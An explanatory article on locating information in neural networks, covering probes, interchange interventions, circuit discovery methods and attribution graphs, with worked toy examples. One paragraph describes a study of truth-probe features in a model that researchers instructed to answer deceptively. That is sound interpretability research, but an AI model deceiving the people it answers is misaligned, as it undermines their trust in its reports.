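# Circuit analysis, iterative null-space projection and causal effect analysis: how they locate information in neural networks

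## What does it mean for information to be located inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that training sets automatically. It takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, computes many intermediate numbers, and produces an output. Nobody decides in advance what these intermediate numbers represent. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, have to work out after training where a network holds a given piece of information, such as the tense of a verb or the number of objects in a picture, and whether the output depends on it.

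Three families of methods try to locate information in a neural network. Circuit analysis looks for a small subset of the network's parts that is enough to produce one behaviour. Iterative null-space projection removes information about a property from the network's intermediate values, so that researchers can see what the network does without it. Causal effect analysis changes something in the input or inside the network and measures how much the output changes. All three are closely related to the interchange intervention, which copies intermediate values from one run of a network into another. A network with two neurons is enough to define this procedure exactly and to show how it can mislead.

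### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. A network computes them in stages called layers, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers. A neuron is a unit that computes a single activation. A component is any named part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer, or one of the attention heads described below.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of parts that communicate through a shared channel. The transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). This vector starts the token's residual stream, which is part of the shared channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the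 sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. A block of ordinary neurons then processes each stream separately. The large language model GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the information it adds stays there until another layer removes it. A property can therefore remain decodable for dozens of layers after the last component that uses it.

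### What a probe can establish

The claim that a network holds a verb's tense in layer 12 can mean three things. It can mean that layer 12 *encodes* tense, so an observer could work out the tense from the activations there. It can also mean that the network *uses* the tense information in layer 12, so changing that information changes the output. The strongest meaning is that the information is in layer 12 and nowhere else. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

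The standard test of encoding is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique. The researcher runs many inputs through the trained network without changing it, collects the activations at one place, trains the probe on them, and measures its accuracy on fresh inputs. This accuracy should be interpreted carefully because a flexible classifier may memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a control, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measures how much worse it does.

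Even with controls of that kind, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe is trained separately from the network, and its score doesn't depend on the network's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond isn't doing anything with the word.

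Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help them tell the answers apart. In one of their designs, a probe still read tense from such a network with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When training started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and nearly equal.

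In a further experiment, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Although this letter had no bearing on the task, probes could still detect it well above chance.

### An interchange intervention on two neurons

Testing for use means changing activations and watching the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain how with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons, h1 and h2:

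h1 = 0.940·x1 − 0.342·x2

h2 = 0.342·x1 + 0.940·x2

score = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the score is positive and "false" otherwise. The network computes "x1 and x2", and gets all four possible inputs right:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | score | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.800 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.518 | false |
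| 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.080 | true |

A probe can read x1 from the first neuron, h1. The value of h1 is at least 0.598 when x1 is 1 and at most 0 when x1 is 0, so checking whether h1 is above 0.3 always gives the correct value of x1. The obvious hypothesis is that the network follows a simple algorithm that stores x1 in h1 and x2 in h2, then combines them in the last step.

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. We run the network on the source and record h1, then run it on the base with h1 replaced by the recorded value. We make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm, taking x1 from the source and x2 from the base, and compare its answer with the network's.

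With (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, the algorithm takes x1 = 1 from the source and x2 = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". In the network, h1 = 0.598 comes from the source run and h2 = 0.940 from the base run. The score is 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.262, so the network outputs "false". Although x1 can be read perfectly from h1, copying h1 from the source run into the base run does not have the same effect as copying x1 in the algorithm.

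Switching x1 on adds 1.282 to the score, 0.940 through h1 and 0.342 through h2. Copying h1 adds only the 0.940, so the score ends up 0.342 below the correct 0.080.

One failed swap shows that the hypothesis is not an exact description, but researchers usually want to measure how nearly it holds. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already defined interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of swaps, over all ordered pairs of base and source, after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Four inputs make sixteen pairs. For h1, only the pair above fails, so the IIA is 15 of 16, or 93.75 percent. The IIA for h2 is the same, because only the swap with base (1,1) and source (0,1) fails.

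That is less impressive than it sounds, because copying an activation with no influence on the output would score 75 percent here. The unaltered base answer matches the algorithm in twelve of the sixteen cases. Some of the successes are also accidents. With base (0,1) and source (1,0), copying h1 gives 0.940 + 0.940 − 1.8 = 0.080, which is "true", as predicted. But h1 also depends weakly on x2, and the source's x2 is 0, so the copied value lacks the usual deduction of 0.342. That error cancels the 0.342 missing from h2. IIA compares only outputs, so a cancelled error scores the same as a correct mechanism.

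A starker case in the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows that a network's correct answers on ordinary inputs don't establish which method it uses internally. Another two-neuron network for "and", with different weights, answers all four inputs correctly, but six of its 32 swaps give the wrong output, so its IIA is 81.25 percent.

Researchers often call this procedure activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prefer to use "activation patch" for any overwriting of a network's internal vectors and "interchange intervention" only when the new value comes from a run on another input.

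Researchers often apply it to language models without first specifying a complete algorithm. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model first completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher stores the activations, runs the model on the same sentence about Germany, and copies in the stored activations one component at a time. If copying in a component's activations shifts the answer from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses in that context.

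### Directions instead of neurons

The failed swap rested on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that x1 must live in a single neuron. Draw h1 along a horizontal axis and h2 along a vertical one, so that each input becomes a point. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 moves the point by (0.940, 0.342), along a line tilted 20 degrees from the horizontal. Switching x2 moves it by (−0.342, 0.940), at right angles to that line. (The figures 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) Turning the axes by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

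y1 = 0.940·h1 + 0.342·h2 = x1

y2 = −0.342·h1 + 0.940·h2 = x2

We now repeat the swap, copying y1 instead of h1. The base input (0, 1) has rotated coordinates (0, 1), so copying y1 = 1 from the source gives the new point (1, 1). In the original axes, this point is h1 = 0.598, h2 = 1.282, which gives a score of 0.080 and the answer "true". Every other swap also succeeds, so IIA rises to 100 percent. These successes are no longer luck, because the neurons always end up with exactly the values that the network would compute for an input made of the source's x1 and the base's x2.

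The network is the same in both tests. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative result "spurious" because it reflected the choice of axes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes the general point that swapping neurons one by one assumes a variable sits in particular neurons, while networks often spread it over overlapping directions. A null result from an interchange intervention therefore applies only to the places the researcher tried. In a large network nobody knows the right angle beforehand, so the 2023 paper's method, distributed alignment search, learns it by training. The toy case is easier because, with no non-linear step between inputs and neurons, a rotation can undo the first layer's weights exactly.

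Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore no more natural places to look for information than any other directions in it. So a location in a transformer is a layer, a token position or a component, and often a direction within the activations there.

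### When reading and using come apart

Experiments that apply both tests to the same network find that the tests can disagree in either direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network processes an image as a set of patches, plus one extra position, the CLS token, that collects information from the whole image. Huang and Chang took an image with one object and another with the same object plus a second one, then copied the activation of the shared object's patch from the two-object image into the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count from such patches poorly. In the last layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the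 answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token about as accurately by the middle layers, but swapping its activation changed the answer only near the final layers.

The second half of that finding fits the additive design of the residual stream. By the last layers, the CLS token has apparently already received the relevant information, and the count remains elsewhere without affecting the output. The first half is less certain because Huang and Chang used linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations. A more flexible probe might have found more in the middle layers. The swaps were also imprecise. Copying a patch from one three-object image into a one-object run raised the count to 2 but never to 3, so the middle-layer patches seem to contain rough information about the total. The evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images.

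In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and got a milder result. They studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They ranked these features both by how heavily the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only by probe weight flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

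Some of that gap follows from the selection, since the shared features were picked partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The features that only the probe favoured still influence the answer at about eight times the random rate. Probe weights therefore give some information about which features the model uses, but they are a poor guide. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that the link between what a direction reveals and how well it steers the output depends on the model. In two Llama models, directions that reveal a concept's broader category also steer the output fairly well, while in Qwen3 14B they are often readable but give only weak control.

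### Here and nowhere else

The claim that information sits in only one place is the hardest to support, and it is false even in the toy network. Each of the four inputs produces a different value of h1 and a different value of h2, so a probe that could memorise a table of four entries would recover both x1 and x2 from either neuron alone. Even the weaker claim that h2 encodes x1 depends on the kind of probe allowed, because a probe limited to a single threshold would get x1 right on only three of the four inputs.

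Real networks also have redundancy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) connects this to what philosophers call causal overdetermination, where an outcome has several causes and each would have been enough. If two components can each supply a fact, disabling either one doesn't change the output, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after a patch as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere, but in a redundant network the patched component may encode it too.

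A successful intervention at one location also does not show that the information is only there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared two ways of finding a stored fact, such as a landmark's city. Causal tracing, a relative of the interchange intervention, disturbs a run with random noise and then restores activations one location at a time. The second method rewrites the fact by editing the weights of a chosen layer. Edits to early and middle layers worked well even where tracing identified other layers, and editing success was essentially unrelated to the traced location.

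*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best possible edit to 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. The edit worked as well as anyone could expect, but the paper concludes that this does not support the idea that truthfulness is localised in those heads. The edit's success could be evidence for that idea only if comparable edits to other heads worked less well.

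### Where the grouping of methods comes from

Circuit analysis, iterative null-space projection and causal effect analysis were developed separately, but this section discusses them together because a 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes them all as covered by the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, as "x1 and x2" does for the toy network once the axes are rotated. The paper lists causal effect estimation, causal mediation analysis, iterated null-space projection and circuit-based explanation. It also lists LIME, which doesn't help locate information because it fits a simple model to a network's inputs and outputs without using its internal workings.

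"Causal effect analysis" thus merges two entries on that list, causal effect estimation and mediation analysis. Causal effect estimation measures how much a concept in the world affects a network's output, without considering the network's interior. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates it with CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews for testing explanation methods, by estimating how much the quality of the food at a meal changes the star rating that a network predicts from the review. Mediation analysis changes the input and measures how much of the effect on the output passes through a chosen internal component, so it is the only one of the two that concerns a place in the network.

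## What is a circuit, and how is one found?

Circuit analysis grew out of work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that the weights between features form circuits that people can read as algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

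One of Olah and colleagues' main examples is a family of neurons that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. The strong positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation lie along the shape of the curve, so pieces of curve in the right places excite the later neuron. The researchers also set the weights by hand based on this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

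Many neurons are hard to analyze this way because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Because of this problem, researchers then had to decide what the parts of a circuit should be.

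### The network as a graph

Research on language models has mostly used larger parts than neurons. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which contain the ordinary neurons. An edge runs from one node to another when the earlier node's output forms part of the later node's input. Because all nodes share the residual stream, each has an edge to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

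A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges, that is enough to produce one behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the usual workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The researcher picks a behaviour, inputs that bring it out and a number that measures it, decides how finely to divide the network into nodes, and then removes parts until only those that matter for the behaviour remain. The same network may yield a different circuit if the researcher chooses other inputs or another measure.

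To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, the researcher ablates the rest of the network, which means running the whole network but giving everything outside the circuit uninformative values. Deleting those components wouldn't work, because later components still need some input. The share of the behaviour that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compute it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole network's performance on ordinary inputs, b′ is its performance on altered inputs that call for a different answer, and m is the circuit's performance. A circuit that does as well as the whole network on ordinary inputs scores 1, and one that does only as well as the network on altered inputs scores 0.

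### What to put in place of a missing part

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, which is simple but arbitrary, because later components may rely on the activation's usual level. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Averaging keeps the information that is constant across those inputs and removes the information that varies. For example, if a head always outputs a name, but a different one for each input, its average still shows that a name is present but not which one.

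Resample ablation substitutes the value from a run on another input, usually called the corrupted input. It is an interchange intervention with the corrupted input as the source. Conmy and colleagues, following earlier work on testing interpretability hypotheses, argue for it because zeros and averages push the network into states that no real input would produce. But it isn't always the best choice. They tested their search method on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were known in advance, and the method did badly with resampled values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

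The two-neuron network that computes "x1 and x2" makes the differences concrete. For the input (1,1) its score, h1 + h2 − 1.8, is 0.080, just enough for "true". Over the four inputs h1 averages 0.299 and h2 averages 0.641. These are the scores for (1,1) after each kind of ablation:

| Neuron replaced | by zero | by its mean | by its value for (0,1) | by its value for (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
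| h1 | −0.518 | −0.219 | −0.860 | 0.422 |
| h2 | −1.202 | −0.561 | −0.262 | −0.860 |

Replacing either neuron with its mean or with zero changes the answer to "false", so the circuit contains both. But resampling h1 from (1,0) leaves the answer "true", so a researcher who used only that corrupted input would conclude that the network doesn't need h1 for the input (1,1).

The result also depends on how performance is measured. Fixing either neuron at its mean makes the network answer "false" to every input, which is right for three of the four. Fixing both neurons at their means gives the same accuracy, so by accuracy alone, a circuit of one neuron is no better than an empty one.

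Ablation doesn't show what either neuron carries. Suppose a second network has h1 = x1 and h2 = x2 exactly, and the same final step. Its neurons average 0.5, and replacing either one with 0.5 changes the score for (1,1) from 0.2 to −0.3. Ablation leads to the same conclusion for both networks, even though each neuron holds a mixture of inputs in the first and a single input in the second. The interchange intervention distinguishes them, because swapping single neurons always works in the second network and sometimes fails in the first.

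### Testing a connection instead of a component

Ablating a head changes the input of every later component, so a large effect doesn't reveal which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct influence of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which may be another head or the final output. It takes four forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output:

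1. Run the network on the original input and store all activations.
2. Run it on the altered input and store those too.
3. Run it on the original input with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. MLP blocks recompute as usual. Record what the receiver computes.
4. Run it on the original input once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. Compare the output with that of the unaltered run.

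Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them, so only the direct connection can carry the change. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the technique to any number of paths.

A connection tested this way can still belong to many longer routes, because the receiver passes the change on to everything downstream. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, therefore score complete paths from input to output, subtracting the effect of one path at a time. Their method recovered 97.5 percent of the nodes in the best-known hand-built circuit, that of Wang and colleagues, but only 47.6 percent of its edges.

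### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this answer simply by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

They built test sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and "Mary" scored higher than "John" 99.3 percent of the time. For ablations, they used average activations over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

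At each position, an attention head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key from every position up to that point. The comparison determines how strongly the head attends to each of those tokens, meaning how much weight it gives them. The head then copies a weighted mix of other vectors, called values, from those tokens. One head can therefore influence another by changing where the second head attends (through its queries or keys) or what it copies (through its values).

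Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits at the end of the sentence. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name mover heads, strongly raised the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and seem to copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through each head's value weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The input name was among the top five more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

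Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching paths into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching these four heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from the subject (S).

They then tested whether these four heads pass on the name "John" itself, the position where "John" first occurred, or both. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which one or both signals were reversed or randomised. The resulting logit difference fits the sum 2.31·P + 0.99·T. P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice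 as much as the name does. This experiment is an interchange intervention with carefully chosen sources, not an ablation, and it does establish something about the content of the heads' outputs.

Finally, patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads led to heads that act at the second "John". Some attend straight back to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, which depends on still earlier heads that mark each word with the one before. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

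| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | at the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | at the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | at the last word, pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
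| Name mover | 3 | at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names when the regular name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, makes backup heads more likely.

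They scored the circuit in three ways. One was faithfulness, on which the circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, or 87 percent of its performance. They kept all the MLP blocks intact for this measurement, since the circuit covers only attention heads. The model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are knocked out.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. The test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the two. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop equally in both. This was roughly true for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But the circuit is far from complete by this test, because a search that added heads one by one to maximize the gap between the two found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

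Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, with that set removed, also removing the head changed the result. All 26 heads passed, though a few changed the result by little more than 1 percent of the original logit difference.

A stripped-down circuit of thirteen heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model on the faithfulness test. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to include the other thirteen heads. The completeness test does, because the smaller circuit fails it even on random sets. But when the sets are chosen by adversarial search, both circuits fail about equally badly.

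If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the account claims, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

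The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study when GPT-2 small fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent. This is well below 99.3 percent, perhaps because the paper requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

### Removing edges one at a time

Building that circuit took dozens of patching experiments, and people had to judge which to run next from the results so far. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It compares outputs by their KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

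1. Start with the complete graph, and store the activations from a run on corrupted inputs.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries by the corrupted value and run the network.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

One of their tests was the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the hand-built circuit. ACDC is worse at finding components that work against the right answer. On indirect object identification, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. Conmy and colleagues also mention a case in which the order of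 testing changed the result.

The toy network shows why the order in which the algorithm examines edges can matter. Its graph has six edges: one from each input to each neuron, and one from each neuron to the output. To remove an edge from an input, the algorithm replaces the input's value on that edge with the mean, 0.5. It keeps an edge only if removing it changes one of the four answers. If the algorithm examines h2 first, it keeps the edge from x1 to h2, because removing that edge takes the score for (1,1) to −0.091, which changes that answer. It later removes the edge from x2 to h1, because the score for (1,1) is then 0.251 and all four answers are right, which leaves five edges.

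Now suppose it examines h1 first. It removes the edge from x2 to h1, as before. With that edge gone, removing the edge from x1 to h2 brings the score for (1,1) to 0.080, which is still "true", and the other three answers are also right. So it removes this edge too, leaving four edges that run from x1 through h1 to the output and from x2 through h2 to the output.

This smaller circuit answers every input correctly and looks just like the hypothesis that the interchange intervention rejected, with x1 in h1 and x2 in h2. The two missing edges push the score for (1,1) in opposite directions by 0.171 each, so the effects of removing them cancel out. Bleher (2026) similarly argues in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that suppressing a group of neurons together can have effects that testing them one by one would not reveal. He proposes recording these group effects directly, and has so far tried this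 on very small networks.

### Estimating all edges at once

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, which becomes impractical for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the tests by an estimate. Training a network already relies on gradients, which give the rate at which a loss changes when some internal value changes slightly. One backward pass, running from the output back to the input, computes all of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the size of the change that patching would make. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, the score of the edge from node u to node v is

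score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the ordinary input, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted input, and L is the loss, whose gradient is taken on the ordinary input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

In the toy network, let the ordinary input be (1,1), the corrupted input be (0,0), and the quantity of interest be the network's score. The gradient of the score with respect to h1 is 1, so the estimate for the edge from h1 to the output is (0 − 0.598) × 1 = −0.598. Actually patching the edge gives the same change, moving the score from 0.080 to −0.518. The estimate is exact because the score is a plain sum of the two neurons. If the quantity of interest were the true-or-false answer instead, the gradient would be zero, since a tiny change in either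 neuron doesn't flip the answer, and EAP would estimate zero effect for both neurons.

Real networks fall between these cases. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit), and the estimates were on average about twice too large. EAP still recovered hand-built circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built circuits are an imperfect standard, and Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can resemble one without being faithful. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, partly because EAP gave too little weight to an edge the behaviour needs, the one from the input to the first MLP block.

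Their remedy, EAP-IG, borrows the idea of integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m steps on a straight line from the corrupted input z′ to the ordinary input z:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

A value that has no effect at one end of the line may have one further along, and the average includes that effect. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered run, where all its gradients are zero. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

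On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But on indirect object identification, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching passed 0.8.

### Learning which edges to keep

Another way is to let training choose the circuit. The network's own weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a number between 0 and 1, its mask, that blends the ordinary activation with the corrupted one. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible to 0. At the end the researcher rounds them to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, which puts masks on components. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put them on edges.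 They compared three methods on indirect object identification, with circuits that leave out 96.6 percent of the edges:

| Method | Passes through the network | Time, 200 sentences | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | about one forward pass per edge | 18,783 s | 0.92 |
| EAP | two forward, one backward | 21 s | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | forward and backward at every training step | 2,756 s | 0.25 |

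Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning found a circuit that does better than chance. With 100,000 sentences, Edge Pruning was also the fastest, at 3,042 seconds against 12,260 for EAP, because its number of training steps stayed the same. Running ACDC on that many sentences was not feasible. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues say, and the number of edges grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues describe the amount of computation as exponential in the number of nodes, which overstates it.

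Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to look for the circuit that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False" in CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. When the prompt included written instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges reached 79.25 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for the whole model. Although their accuracy was similar, the circuit and the model gave different answers to 10 percent of the questions. A thousand edges are still too many to read, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit.

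Masks can also cover finer parts, such as individual activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learned such masks in models whose weights are mostly zero, and found much smaller circuits than those found using gradient scores at the same level of performance.

### Attribution graphs

All these searches return heads, MLP blocks or edges between them, and someone still has to work out what each one does. A single head may also have many unrelated functions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic went back to features as the units. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a graph of features for one prompt at a time, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

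The first step is to train a stand-in for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts.

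Half is too little to explain the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate nodes and freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The correction guarantees this agreement, so the agreement does not show that the two models work in the same way.

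Freezing also makes the influence of one feature on another linear, which gives the edges a clear meaning. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps those with most influence on the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

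For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route passes through features that promote the word's first letter in its correct position in the acronym, and the routes meet at features that promote the output "DAG".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues check it by intervening on the original model. They push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. The graph provides hypotheses about how the original model works, and the evidence for them comes from the interventions.

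The method does not always produce a readable graph. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's papers, reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about 25 percent of prompts. The published examples therefore show what the method can find, but are a less reliable guide to its typical results.

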